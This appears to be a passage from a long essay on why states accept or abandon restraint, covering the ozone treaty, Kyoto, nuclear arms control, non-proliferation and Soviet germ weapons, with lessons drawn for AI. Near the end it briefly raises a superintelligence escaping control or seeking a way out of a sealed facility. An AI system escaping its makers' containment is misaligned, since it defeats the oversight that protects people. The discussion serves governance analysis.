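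In 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica in early spring was about 40% lower than in the 1960s. This "ozone hole" had grown to the size of the United States by the time more than sixty countries met in Montreal in September 1987. The Americans had proposed cutting CFCs by 95%, while the European Community wanted only a freeze. They settled on a 50% cut by 1998 and a freeze, starting in 1992, on the main halons, which are related chemicals that contain bromine.

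### What governments knew when they signed

In *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*, Richard Benedick (2005), the chief American negotiator, told the US Senate that the danger was unproven when the treaty was negotiated. Thirty years of measurements had shown no statistically meaningful loss of ozone over the middle latitudes. Models predicted no global loss for at least twenty years at existing emissions, and their results changed each time researchers refined them. The few measurements of ultraviolet light at ground level showed a decrease. Benedick therefore describes the treaty as preventive action, in which governments accepted real short-term costs to avoid a speculative danger.

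The ozone hole was a warning incident, a visible accident or near miss that makes a larger danger easier to believe in. Accounts differ on how much it influenced the treaty. Sunstein believes the discovery changed the politics of the talks because it was so vivid, and notes that DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, later supported a freeze. Benedick recalls that most scientists regarded the hole as an anomaly because it did not fit their models and might have had natural causes. He told his delegation never to exaggerate the evidence. Both accounts may be right, since the hole could worry voters and legislators before scientists agreed on its cause.

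The Antarctic ozone hole's influence on the treaty is clearer after the signing. About two weeks later, scientists on an Antarctic expedition reported high chlorine levels and the worst seasonal ozone loss so far. In March 1988 an international panel reported that ozone had also declined over North America, Europe, the Soviet Union, China and Japan, and that CFCs and halons had caused the hole. The models behind the treaty had not predicted the hole or how much ozone would be lost elsewhere. In 1990 governments agreed to eliminate CFCs by 2000, and the treaty's list of controlled chemicals later grew from 8 to more than 90.

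The warning could easily have come too late. Chlorine over Antarctica tripled from its natural level of 0.6 parts per billion with no visible effect on ozone, but once it passed 2 parts per billion, the ozone collapsed. American and Japanese satellites did not flag the collapse because programmers had set the computers to reject readings so far below the predicted levels. Governments that waited for gradual damage would have had no sign of where the limit lay. Experimenters have built the same uncertainty into laboratory games about climate thresholds.

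### The American calculation

Sunstein argues that domestic self-interest led the United States both to support the Montreal Protocol and to reject the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on greenhouse gases. The table gives his figures for the costs and benefits to the United States alone.

| Billions of dollars | Benefits | Costs | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Montreal, with all members taking part** | 3,575 | 21 | +3,554 |
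| **Montreal cuts made by the United States alone** | 1,373 | 21 | +1,352 |
| **Kyoto, with all members taking part** | 12 | 325 | −313 |
| **Kyoto cuts made by the United States alone** | 0 | 325 | −325 |

The Montreal figures, in 1985 dollars, come from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at the time of the treaty. Sunstein compiled the Kyoto figures, in 1990 dollars, from work by the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer.

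The EPA estimated that cutting CFCs would bring the United States benefits worth about 65 times the cost, even if no other country joined in. The United States therefore faced neither a prisoner's dilemma nor a trust game, because cutting CFCs was in its interest whatever other countries did.

The United States still had reason to want a treaty. The EPA projected that the ozone layer would shrink by 15.7% by 2050 without controls, 10.4% with American cuts alone and 1.9% with the treaty. By 2100, the projected losses were 50%, 49% and 1.2%. Acting alone would have delayed the damage for some decades, until growing use of CFCs in other countries cancelled the gain.

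The benefits in these figures are a measure of the danger, so the figures do not show that low cost mattered and fear did not. The EPA projected more than five million American deaths from skin cancer by 2165 and put a money value on preventing them. Even if the Montreal cuts had cost as much as Kyoto's, the United States would still have gained more than $1 trillion by making them on its own. Worldwide, Montreal may not have been much cheaper than Kyoto. Sunstein roughly estimates, from a Canadian study, that Montreal cost $235 billion and brought net benefits of about $900 billion. He uses figures of between $217 billion and $338 billion for Kyoto's worldwide cost.

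The estimated danger from ozone loss justified a high price, but politicians never had to ask American voters to pay it. The estimate was also open to dispute. It counted deaths almost two centuries ahead, used a low discount rate that gave them considerable weight, and came from an agency that may have wanted the treaty. Sunstein replies that the decision should be explained by how officials saw the costs and benefits at the time.

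### Kyoto, where the danger was acknowledged and the cost was high

The Kyoto Protocol would have required the United States to cut its greenhouse gas emissions to 7% below 1990 levels. American leaders acknowledged the problem, and in 1992 the United States had been the first industrialised country to ratify the UN's general convention on climate change. But in 1997 the Senate resolved unanimously that the country should not sign any agreement that would seriously harm its economy or leave developing countries without commitments. President Clinton's administration signed the protocol in 1998 but never submitted it to the Senate, and President Bush rejected it in 2001.

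The refusal of Kyoto does little to separate the two explanations, even though the danger was recognised and the forgone value was high, because the treaty promised to do very little about the danger. Nordhaus and Boyer put the worldwide cost of climate change at about $4 trillion, but they expected Kyoto to reduce warming by only 0.03°C by 2100. China and India had no limits, past emissions would go on warming the planet, and the countries with limits had to go only slightly below their 1990 emissions. The worldwide benefits in Sunstein's table come to $96 billion, about 2% of the expected damage. A government could dread climate change and still refuse to pay $325 billion for such a small reduction, so its refusal is weak evidence about what it would have paid for a treaty that worked.

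The countries that did join give Sunstein better evidence. Russia agreed to keep its emissions at their 1990 level when economic decline had already cut them by about 30%, which left it with valuable permits to sell. Germany's emissions had fallen further than its target required because East German industry had collapsed. Where meeting the targets required real sacrifice, many governments were missing them. By 2003 Canada's emissions had risen 24% when its target was a 6% cut, and Spain's had risen 42% when its limit was a 15% rise. The deadline was still at least five years away, but this record contrasts sharply with the nearly perfect compliance under Montreal.

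Britain also changed sides, resisting controls when Imperial Chemical Industries, one of its largest companies, was a major exporter of CFCs, but favouring Kyoto when British emissions were already 5% below their 1990 level. Environmental concern in Britain had grown in the meantime, so cost may not be the whole explanation, but in each case the government's position was consistent with the cost to Britain.

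### Did anyone act on the figures?

In *Ozone Histories of Convenience* (2012), Reiner Grundmann, a scholar of science and technology, denies that cost-benefit analysis was the reason for the American position. In his account, a coalition of scientists and officials pushed for strong controls despite long resistance from the Reagan White House. It helped that American manufacturers wanted their European competitors to face similar rules, and that the European Community gave up its opposition after Greens first won seats in the German parliament.

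Grundmann recommends Benedick's book on the negotiations as the fullest account, but Sunstein quotes the same book to support the opposite view. In it, Benedick called a study by the President's Council of Economic Advisers "a major break". The study found that preventing skin cancer deaths was worth far more than the controls would cost, even on the industry's own cost estimate.

The order of events suggests that the study's figures don't explain why people wanted a treaty, but probably help explain why its opponents failed to stop it. The study appeared in 1987, during a dispute within the administration in which the budget office opposed strong controls and the EPA supported them. By then the United States was already negotiating for deep cuts, and the Senate had voted 80 to 2 for strong action. Ridicule also contributed to Reagan's decision to back strong controls, Benedick told the Senate,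 after some opponents claimed that hats and sunglasses would solve the problem.

Daniel Magraw, in *The Worst of Times, or “It Wouldn’t Be Cool”*, makes a similar objection about Kyoto. Magraw was a US government official for much of 1992 to 2001, and he does not think any commonly accepted cost-benefit analysis did much to set policy. He attributes the American refusal to a Congress hostile to regulation and an administration with close ties to the oil industry and a dislike of international law. The Senate also would not approve environmental treaties, including the Law of the Sea convention, which both industry and the security establishment supported. The paper's title quotes President Bush's answer when one of Magraw's staff asked him why he would not sign the protocol.

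If Magraw is right, some of the opposition to Kyoto would have remained even if the treaty had been much cheaper. But costs also influence politicians through hostility to regulation and loyalty to oil companies, and Sunstein claims only that officials intuitively sensed a bad bargain. Magraw's better point is that Kyoto was meant to be the first of several steps. Developing countries refused to accept limits until rich countries had shown they would cut their own emissions, so an estimate of what Kyoto would achieve by itself leaves out much of the reason for joining.

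In *Comment on Of Montreal and Kyoto*, Orszag and Dinan of the Congressional Budget Office accept that governments respond to domestic costs and benefits, but think the estimates of climate damage leave out most of what there was to fear. They explain that Nordhaus and Boyer asked experts how likely warming was to destroy a quarter of the world's income, then replaced that risk with a much smaller, certain loss. By this method, 2.5°C of warming would cost the United States 0.45% of its national income, compared with 2.83% for Europe and 4.93% for India. Orszag and Dinan suggest that governments should treat emissions cuts more like insurance, as a payment to reduce the risk of ruin.

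This could make climate action in general worth far more to the United States than Sunstein's figures imply. It strengthens the case for Kyoto much less, because a treaty that barely lowers temperatures also does little by itself to lower the chance of catastrophe. Orszag and Dinan show that a government's estimate of its own interest can depend on whether it looks at the average outcome or the worst one. An official who looks only at averages may see little reason for restraint even when the possible disaster is enormous.

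### What made restraint affordable

Companies could replace CFCs and still do what they had used them for. By 1986 American producers had made progress on safe substitutes, and that September a coalition of about 500 producers and users announced that it would accept international controls. Sunstein thinks DuPont changed its position partly to protect its reputation, and that the change was easier because CFCs were not especially profitable. DuPont also hoped to sell the substitutes abroad, and feared that without a broad agreement, production would move to countries outside the treaty.

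The treaty itself helped make restraint cheap. The best technology available in 1987 could not meet its targets, but once companies knew that the market for CFCs would shrink, they had reason to invest in alternatives. Four months after the signing, several hundred industry representatives attended a trade fair for substitutes in Washington. AT&T began to promote a citrus-based solvent for cleaning circuit boards. Substitutes arrived sooner and cost less than experts had predicted. Even Grundmann, who rejects Sunstein's history, agrees that the phase-out proved much easier than the industry had claimed. The final cost is therefore a poor measure of the sacrifice governments thought they were making when they signed, especially in Europe, where officials had expected it to be high.

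The ozone treaty limits trade in the controlled chemicals with non-members, so a country that refused to join would lose suppliers and customers as membership grew. These limits also reduced the danger that factories would move abroad. Sunstein considers the trade sanctions a strong incentive to comply, and points out that the Kyoto Protocol had no such sanctions.

Poorer countries needed a different incentive to join. Countries with less than a quarter of the world's people had produced over 90% of its CFCs, and an Indian diplomat told Benedick that the ozone layer was a "Rich man’s problem – rich man’s solution." Skin cancer from ozone loss mainly threatens people with light skin, so some poorer countries perceived less shared danger. The treaty let developing countries increase their CFC use, up to a limit, for ten years before they had to cut it. Richer members also paid into what became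 the Multilateral Fund, which started with $400 million. Some proposals for AI include similar payments.

The fund is still running. In November 2026, members agreed on a budget of $695 million for the next three years, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's administrative office. Of that, $360 million is new money and the rest is unspent funds. The payments also protected the donors, because growing CFC use in poor countries would have undone the donors' own cuts.

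### Cheating and its detection

Every country has ratified the Montreal Protocol, and its members have phased out 99.5% of the chemicals that deplete ozone. Concentrations of these chemicals in the stratosphere over Antarctica have fallen by about a third since 2000, relative to their level before the ozone hole appeared, according to *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* by the World Meteorological Organization, the United Nations agency for weather and climate. The agency expects the ozone layer to return to its 1980 state by about 2066 over Antarctica and by 2040 over most of the world.

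The size of the ozone hole still varies with the weather. In 2026 it was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring, because strong polar winds kept the air over Antarctica cold. NOAA (2026), the American ocean and atmosphere agency, reported that the hole would have been at least a million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had been as abundant as in 2000.

The treaty has also survived serious cheating. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a chemical once common in insulating foam, had risen even though all members were supposed to have stopped producing it by 2010. They later traced a large part of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again within a few years.

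Cheap substitutes and universal membership had not been enough to prevent the violation. Even when a country gives up almost nothing by banning a chemical, a factory may still save money by using it. But scientists detected the violation by measuring the air, without relying on government reports, and no member left the treaty over it. Emissions more likely fell because the violation was exposed than because people became more afraid of skin cancer again.

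That safeguard is now under strain. Scientists have found a gap between the reported and observed levels of HFC-23, another controlled chemical and a powerful greenhouse gas. NRDC, an American environmental group, compares this gap to the CFC-11 case and warns that several regions have no monitoring stations. Members had set aside $400,000 to evaluate sites for new ones, but at their meeting in November 2026 they could not agree on how the stations would operate. On HFC-23, they encouraged one another to share data voluntarily. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports a WMO warning that the ability to track the recovery is disappearing. Members who no longer worry much about ozone may be less willing to pay for the measurements needed to check compliance with the treaty.

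The phase-out also exempts ozone-depleting chemicals used as feedstocks, the raw materials for making other chemicals, and some of these escape into the air. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes research suggesting that these leaks, together with space debris, could delay the ozone layer's recovery by up to a decade. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025) records that the treaty's members postponed a decision on feedstocks in November 2025.

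### How much did fear contribute?

The regime began because people feared skin cancer. Without that fear, Americans would have had no reason to give up CFC sprays in the 1970s, years before anyone had detected a loss of ozone. But they did not have to give up much, and official concern had weakened by 1982, when the science looked less alarming.

Fear also led governments to tighten the treaty quickly. They moved from a 50% cut to complete elimination within three years, after scientists confirmed that the damage was real and worse than predicted. Companies' interest in selling substitutes helped, and even Imperial Chemical Industries had come to see a commercial opportunity. But new products alone would not explain why governments tightened the limits so soon.

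There is much less evidence that fear has sustained the treaty. Substitutes, trade restrictions and the fund gave members reasons to comply however worried they were. In 2016 members extended the treaty to hydrofluorocarbons, which had replaced many CFCs. Hydrofluorocarbons do little harm to ozone but warm the climate, so members were now using the treaty against a different danger from the one that led them to create it.

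The Montreal Protocol is therefore good evidence that a few years of alarm can produce decades of restraint, provided that governments use those years to make restraint cheap. It gives little reason to think that fear could hold a treaty together while its members kept giving up something valuable that they could not replace.

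## Did fear of nuclear war make states give up weapons they wanted?

Governments that gave up CFCs could buy substitutes, but nothing could replace the atomic bomb. States wanted it for security and influence, but they also dreaded a war in which both sides had it. Nuclear history can therefore show how fear affects states when restraint may mean giving up a great deal. How much they give up depends on the kind of restraint. A state that owns nuclear weapons can decide not to use them, or not to test or deploy certain kinds, and still keep most of their value, while a state that does without them gives up all of it.

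### The Baruch Plan of 1946

The first plan to control the bomb would have barred every country, including the United States, from having it. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* traces the plan to the Acheson-Lilienthal report of March 1946, which was mainly the work of the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. The financier and presidential adviser Bernard Baruch presented the American proposal to a new United Nations commission that June.

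Baruch's speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), called for an International Atomic Development Authority. The authority would control the world's uranium and thorium, run every plant that made dangerous quantities of bomb material, and have the sole right to research atomic explosives. States could do safer work, such as research with small reactors, under its licence. This division would simplify inspection, because any dangerous plant the authority did not run would be a violation.

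Baruch told the commission that "terror is not enough to inhibit the use of the atomic bomb", and that a country needs a guarantee of safety before it gives up a winning weapon. He therefore wanted swift punishment for violations, which no great power could veto. He estimated that a country that seized one of the authority's plants might build a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. Under his plan, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the system of control was working.

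The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. An American telegram by Smith (1946) quotes his call for a treaty to ban the production and use of atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks, all of which were American. In July he rejected Baruch's plan. Nuremberg Media's *Andrei Gromyko Flatly Rejects Baruch Plan at United Nations* (2021), which gives the Soviet side, explains that the plan's authority would not have answered to the Security Council and would have decided by majority vote, where the United States had the majority.

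The commission adopted the plan by ten votes to none on 30 December, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. A New York Herald Tribune report from that day, in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*, describes Gromyko still objecting to the loss of the veto. He could block the plan in the Security Council, so the commission's vote did not guarantee that it would take effect. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

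Each proposal would have left the other side exposed for a time. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory and stop its own bomb project while America still had bombs, and Americans would have known how to build more even after disposing of them. Gromyko's would have required America to destroy its bombs before it could be sure that the Soviet Union was not building any. Even if both governments had preferred a world without the bomb, each would have needed to be almost certain that the other would comply.

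The United States and the Soviet Union may not both have wanted an agreement on international control of atomic energy. Soviet documents in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable. Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build the bomb in August 1945, and the United States tested two bombs in the Pacific during the talks. If Stalin wanted the bomb whatever the Americans did, better assurances would not have saved the Baruch Plan.

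The failure fits Nathan Sears's conclusion that great powers do not act together when they fear each other more than the threat they share. But the shared threat was also smaller than it later became. In mid-1946 the United States had about nine bombs, enough to destroy cities but not to endanger every country. Stalin had to deal with the American monopoly at once, while the perceived mutual danger was still largely in the future.

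### What changed after the Cuban missile crisis?

The danger was much greater by October 1962, when the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. President Kennedy ordered a naval blockade. Almost two weeks after the discovery, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw the missiles. In return Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. According to his aide Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy later said the chance of war had been between one in three and even.

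Within a year, the two governments reached two agreements. One set up the hotline, a direct teleprinter link between Washington and Moscow. During the crisis, an important letter from Khrushchev had taken about twelve hours to reach Kennedy. The hotline reduced the danger of misunderstanding and required almost no sacrifice from either side. A channel between Washington and Beijing for AI incidents might do the same.

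The other agreement was the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Its members could still test underground, as long as no radioactive debris crossed their borders. Kennedy had wanted to ban all tests, but a full ban required inspectors to check whether suspicious tremors were earthquakes or explosions. He asked for seven inspections a year, Khrushchev offered three, and they never agreed on a number.

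The treaty did little to slow the arms race because it still allowed underground testing. American military leaders supported it on condition that the country kept up a vigorous underground programme, and both superpowers carried out well over half of their nuclear tests after signing it. France and China refused to join because they expected to give up more than the countries that signed, as they were building new arsenals and wanted to test in the atmosphere.

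Fear influenced the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, and that fear came from the fallout of atmospheric tests as well as the Cuban missile crisis. Fallout had been turning up in milk and in children's teeth. As with ozone depletion, routine activity caused the harm, and some of it fell on the testing states' own people. Moving tests underground removed most of that harm and let states keep testing.

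Meanwhile, the number of weapons kept growing.

| Date | Nuclear warheads in the world |
|---|---|
| Mid-1946, when Baruch spoke | About 9 |
| 1962, the Cuban missile crisis | Nearly 30,000 |
| Mid-1980s, the peak | More than 70,000 |
| Start of 2026 | 12,187 |

The last two figures come from L'Orient Today's *Monitor sees concerning rise in deployed nuclear weapons* (2026). Much of the growth after 1962 was Soviet. The Soviet Union had only about an eighth as many warheads as the United States during the Cuban missile crisis, and a Soviet diplomat, Vasily Kuznetsov, told an American negotiator afterwards that his country would never let itself be put in that position again. The crisis had made war more frightening and a large arsenal more attractive, so fear increased both the benefit of restraint and the value that restraint would give up.

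The number of nuclear warheads fell steeply as the Cold War ended and the superpowers had less to fear from each other, but the decline has nearly stopped. SIPRI, a Swedish research institute, attributes the continuing decline entirely to the United States and Russia dismantling retired warheads. The number of warheads available for use rose by 141 in 2025, to 9,745, the ninth yearly increase in a row according to Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026). The treaties that limited missile defences, intermediate-range missiles and deployed long-range warheads have all ended.

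### Why has nobody used the bomb since 1945?

States have built about 125,000 nuclear warheads and used two of them in war. There are three main explanations of this restraint.

Deterrence is the most familiar explanation for why states have not used nuclear weapons against their enemies. A state that uses them against a nuclear-armed enemy can expect retaliation, so firing first may be suicidal. This fear of a shared disaster probably explains much of the restraint between Washington and Moscow. Deterrence is a less convincing explanation where the enemy could not retaliate. The United States did not use the bomb in Korea or Vietnam, nor did the Soviet Union in Afghanistan. Their enemies had powerful allies in some of these wars, but deterrence alone seems too simple an explanation.

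The political scientist Nina Tannenwald attributes the non-use of nuclear weapons largely to a taboo, a widespread revulsion that makes leaders regard these weapons as unacceptable. According to the minutes of a 1953 White House meeting, President Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreed that they would somehow have to destroy the taboo. They evidently saw it as an obstacle, even though they did not share the revulsion.

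The third explanation is that nuclear weapons are not very useful militarily. They destroy territory that an army may want to occupy, and they are poorly suited to scattered targets. In 1967, a group of scientists studied their possible use in Vietnam for the Pentagon and found few targets worth attacking with them. The scientists also warned that American bases would be very vulnerable if the other side got such weapons. Before the Gulf War of 1991, General Colin Powell had his staff work out how many small nuclear weapons it would take to seriously damage one Iraqi division in the desert. The number was so large that it discouraged him from pursuing the idea.

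All three explanations have some support, and leaders often had several reasons at once. But none of them implies that states gave up much. A nuclear power that never fires its weapons can still use them to deter an attack, which is the main reason for owning them.

### Would the public support a nuclear strike?

Researchers have used survey experiments to try to separate revulsion at nuclear weapons from calculation about their usefulness. They give people the same scenario but vary one detail at random, so that differences in the answers show the effect of that detail. If a taboo were decisive, people would refuse to use nuclear weapons even when they worked better than the alternatives.

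In *Atomic Aversion*, Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013) asked Americans to read a mock newspaper article about a planned strike on a laboratory in Syria where Al Qaeda was making a nuclear weapon. A nuclear strike always had a 90% chance of success, while a conventional strike had a 90%, 70% or 45% chance. Support for the nuclear strike rose sharply as its advantage grew, reaching 77% when it was twice as likely to work, according to Pacific Standard's *How We Learned to Set Aside Our Moral Qualms*. In another version, the nuclear strike was twice as likely to work but would kill 25,000 civilians, compared with 100 in the conventional strike. In that case, 39% preferred the nuclear strike and 52% said they would approve of it afterwards.

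*Is a Picture Worth 280 Characters?* (Harris and Lin-Greenberg 2024) repeated the main experiment with 1,793 Americans in November 2023 and found the same pattern whether people read a realistic newspaper page or plain text.

Sagan and Valentino later wrote a scenario that resembled President Truman's choice in 1945. The United States is at war with Iran and can either invade, losing 20,000 soldiers, or drop an atomic bomb on a city. According to The Harvard Crimson (2017), Sagan told a Harvard audience that 60% of Americans supported a bombing that would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians. A majority still supported it when it would kill two million. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) describes presenting variations on this scenario to nearly 3,000 Americans. People who had opposed using the bomb became more willing to use it as the expected number of American deaths rose.

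Attitudes are similar in other countries. *Kettles of Hawks* (Dill, Sagan and Valentino, 2022) surveyed people in the United States, Britain, France and Israel. In each country, a majority or nearly a majority supported using nuclear weapons when they were more effective than the alternative, but support fell as civilian deaths rose. Israelis were the most willing to support their use and the British the least.

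A newer experiment found much more reluctance to use nuclear weapons. In *Too brutal for war*, Allison, Herzog and Sukin (2026) asked 1,046 Americans in January 2023 to imagine that Japan was fighting China and Russia over resources in the East China Sea. Each person compared ten pairs of possible American strikes on a weapons factory. The strikes varied at random in target country, weapon type, chance of success (95% or 65%) and number of deaths ("some", "many" or "a massive amount"). When a nuclear strike was more likely to work than a non-nuclear one, people still chose the non-nuclear strike 76% of the time. Nuclear weapons were the least popular of six types even when deaths and effectiveness were equal, though biological and chemical weapons were only slightly more popular.

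Allison and colleagues suggest that people were less willing to choose nuclear weapons because they had a wider range of alternatives. The enemy may also matter, because China and Russia could retaliate with nuclear weapons, unlike Al Qaeda and Iran. Allison and colleagues note that earlier experiments also found less support for nuclear strikes against nuclear-armed enemies, so the apparent taboo may partly be fear of retaliation.

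Other results suggest that people are most receptive to arguments about their own safety. Press and colleagues found that opponents of a nuclear strike mainly worried about setting a precedent that would lead other states to use nuclear weapons against America or its allies. Sagan and Valentino tested this in 2025 by showing people arguments for and against a strike together, as in a real debate. Valentino explains in CISAC's *Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion* that counterarguments largely cancelled the effect of most messages, but the warning about precedent still reduced support for a strike. Moral and legal arguments had much less effect.

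Russian opinion is harder to explain by fear of retaliation. *What the Russian Public Thinks About the Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Smetana and Onderco, 2024) reports a survey that asked 1,600 Russians about scenarios in which Russia was losing a war. 71% opposed a nuclear strike on a NATO base in Poland, even if Russia would otherwise be defeated in the Baltics. 72% opposed a nuclear strike on a military target in Ukraine, even if Russia would otherwise lose Crimea, although Ukraine has no nuclear weapons and no nuclear power has promised to defend it with theirs. Support for striking NATO had barely changed since 2021, despite years of nuclear threats from Russian politicians.

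These surveys are weak evidence about why leaders have held back, because answering a questionnaire is very different from deciding to launch. *Nuclear Shibboleths*, a paper in the journal *International Organization*, calls the evidence impressive but argues that theoretical problems in this research make it a poor guide to the past and future non-use of nuclear weapons. The experiments do show that public revulsion would probably not stop a president who wanted to use the bomb, at least against an enemy who could not hit back.

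### Why most states never built the bomb

In 1963 Kennedy worried that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Only nine have them today. The main legal barrier to their spread is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970 and now includes nearly every country. It recognises five nuclear powers: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. The other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and to let international inspectors check their civilian nuclear plants. In exchange they get access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five powers promise to negotiate towards disarmament in good faith.

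The five nuclear-weapon states gave up little, because they kept their weapons and the treaty made it harder for anyone else to get them. How much the other members gave up depended on how dangerous their neighbours were and who would protect them. A country whose neighbours also stayed without nuclear weapons might be safer without them too, because building a bomb could start a local arms race. Many governments had little use for the bomb anyway.

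Restraint is hardest to explain in countries that had the means to build nuclear weapons and a serious enemy. West Germany and Japan relied on American promises to defend them, with nuclear weapons if necessary. South Korea and Taiwan both began work towards a bomb, and the United States pressed them to stop. South Korea risked losing American support, which was worth more to it than a few bombs of its own. Security guarantees offset what these countries gave up by not having the bomb, much as the Multilateral Fund offset the costs of complying with the ozone treaty for its poorer members.

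Four countries gave up nuclear weapons they had built or inherited. South Africa dismantled six bombs around 1990, as Cuban troops left neighbouring Angola, the Cold War ended and white rule approached its end. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine inherited warheads when the Soviet Union broke up, although Moscow controlled the launch codes. Ukraine gave up about 1,900 long-range warheads in return for reactor fuel and a 1994 promise by Russia, Britain and the United States to respect its borders. Russia broke that promise in 2014 and again in 2022, and other governments can see that Ukraine had disarmed without an ally committed to defending it.

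Four countries built nuclear weapons outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. India lost a border war with China in 1962, and China tested its first nuclear weapon two years later. Pakistan lost a war with India in 1971, three years before India tested a nuclear device. Israel feared destruction by its neighbours. North Korea joined the treaty but withdrew in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. All four had reason to fear nuclear war, perhaps more than most countries, but they were more afraid of enemies they thought they could not deter in any other way.

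The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has probably prevented several arms races, but few threatened countries have gone without the bomb because they feared nuclear war. Countries that badly wanted it usually gave it up only after they gained protection, came under pressure or saw their circumstances change.

### The secret Soviet germ weapons

States feared biological weapons when they agreed to ban them in 1972, but the nuclear powers also had little need of them, so either reason could explain the ban. The Soviet Union's later actions help to separate the two explanations. It signed the ban and then greatly expanded its programme, much of it inside Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox and tried to use new genetic engineering methods to make germs resistant to antibiotics.

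A smallpox weapon would have been especially dangerous to its makers because the virus spreads from person to person and countries were ending routine vaccination as the disease disappeared. Soviet leaders had publicly agreed that biological weapons threatened humanity, but they still prepared one that could have spread back and killed their own people.

Soviet leaders apparently thought biological weapons were worth having even alongside a nuclear arsenal. The treaty provided no inspections, so they could cheat with little risk. Suspicion of the United States also mattered. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who later moved to America, said that until he visited American sites in 1991, he had believed the United States had a secret programme too. If other officials believed the same, they would have seen compliance as falling behind. Either way, the case counts against the idea that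 agreeing about a danger is enough to make states give up a weapon.

The Soviet biological weapons programme also shows how a government can respond when weapons development goes wrong. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia admitted the truth only in 1992. The leak could have warned the whole world, but secrecy prevented that, and the programme continued.

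### How far does the nuclear record apply to AI?

Fear of war has restrained the use of nuclear weapons far more than their possession. If governments mainly fear what a rival would do with advanced AI, they will probably treat it as they treated the bomb. They would build it, try to keep up with their rivals, and perhaps agree on a hotline and some limits on use.

If states come to see building superintelligence as equivalent to launching a nuclear weapon, the record is more encouraging, because leaders have been extremely reluctant to launch. But states can benefit from having missiles without launching them, and they would get nothing from a superintelligence they never built. Restraint on AI would therefore require a sacrifice more like disarmament, justified by a fear comparable to the fear of launching, and the nuclear powers have never faced that combination.

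Fear of AI catastrophe would also have to form without the kind of evidence that exists for nuclear weapons. Hiroshima showed what a nuclear weapon does, and a leader considering a nuclear strike on a nuclear-armed enemy knows that the enemy can retaliate. Experts still disagree about whether a superintelligence would escape control. A nuclear launch is also a single, unmistakable act, whereas AI developers may not know which training run will produce a dangerous system.

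The closest nuclear parallel comes from before the first test. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic explosion might set fire to the atmosphere and destroy all life. The danger came from developing the bomb, so winning the war would not have protected anyone from it. The scientists' calculations convinced them it could not happen, and the project went ahead. Arthur Compton, one of its leaders, later told the writer Pearl Buck that they would have stopped if the chance had been more than about three in a million, although others on the project disputed this account. If Compton was right, even people who feared a German bomb were prepared to give up the race over a very small risk of extinction. But they could settle the question with known physics, and nobody can yet do a comparable calculation for superintelligence.

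The test ban suggests a less demanding approach, in which governments keep developing a technology but move the work to where it can do less harm. For AI, this might mean training and testing powerful systems only in sealed facilities. Rock reliably contained most of the radiation from underground tests, but a superintelligence might look for a way out. The approach would therefore work for AI only if the system's makers could build a container it could not escape.

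## Why have states left agreements that once held?

States' reasons for obeying a treaty can change even if its text stays the same for decades. The danger may come to look smaller, restraint may mean giving up more, or a member may decide that its own restraint no longer does much to prevent the disaster. Since 2002, three nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow have ended and five European countries have left the ban on landmines. The governments that left mostly argued that holding back now put them at too great a disadvantage, and they rarely denied the original danger.

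### The treaty against missile defences

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 not to build nationwide defences against each other's long-range missiles. They feared that such defences would make war more likely, because a country with effective defences might think it could strike first and survive the retaliation. Its rival would also build more missiles to get through. Neither side gave up much, because the interceptors of the time would probably have failed against a large attack.

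President George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001 that the United States would withdraw from the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, and it left six months later. In his speech, published by the White House as *President Discusses National Missile Defense* (2001), he argued that the old hostility with Moscow had gone and that the greatest threats now came from terrorists and "rogue states". The formal notice, reprinted in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdrawal From the ABM Treaty*, added that several states were developing long-range missiles, so the United States had to build defences against them.

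By the time the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, Americans worried less about a Russian attack, and restraint meant giving up more. A shield against a handful of missiles from a country like North Korea had become more useful, and it was easier to build than one against thousands. Emery-Xu and colleagues emphasise that defences had begun to look workable. That was probably necessary for the withdrawal, but a president who still dreaded an arms race with Moscow might have kept the treaty anyway.

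Vladimir Putin called the withdrawal a mistake in *Russian President Vladimir Putin's response to the U.S. decision to withdraw* (2001), but said it did not threaten Russia, whose missiles could penetrate missile defences. The friendly relations on which Bush relied did not last. In 2018 Putin presented several new nuclear weapons, including a nuclear-powered cruise missile, as Russia's answer to American missile defence.

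### The ban on intermediate-range missiles

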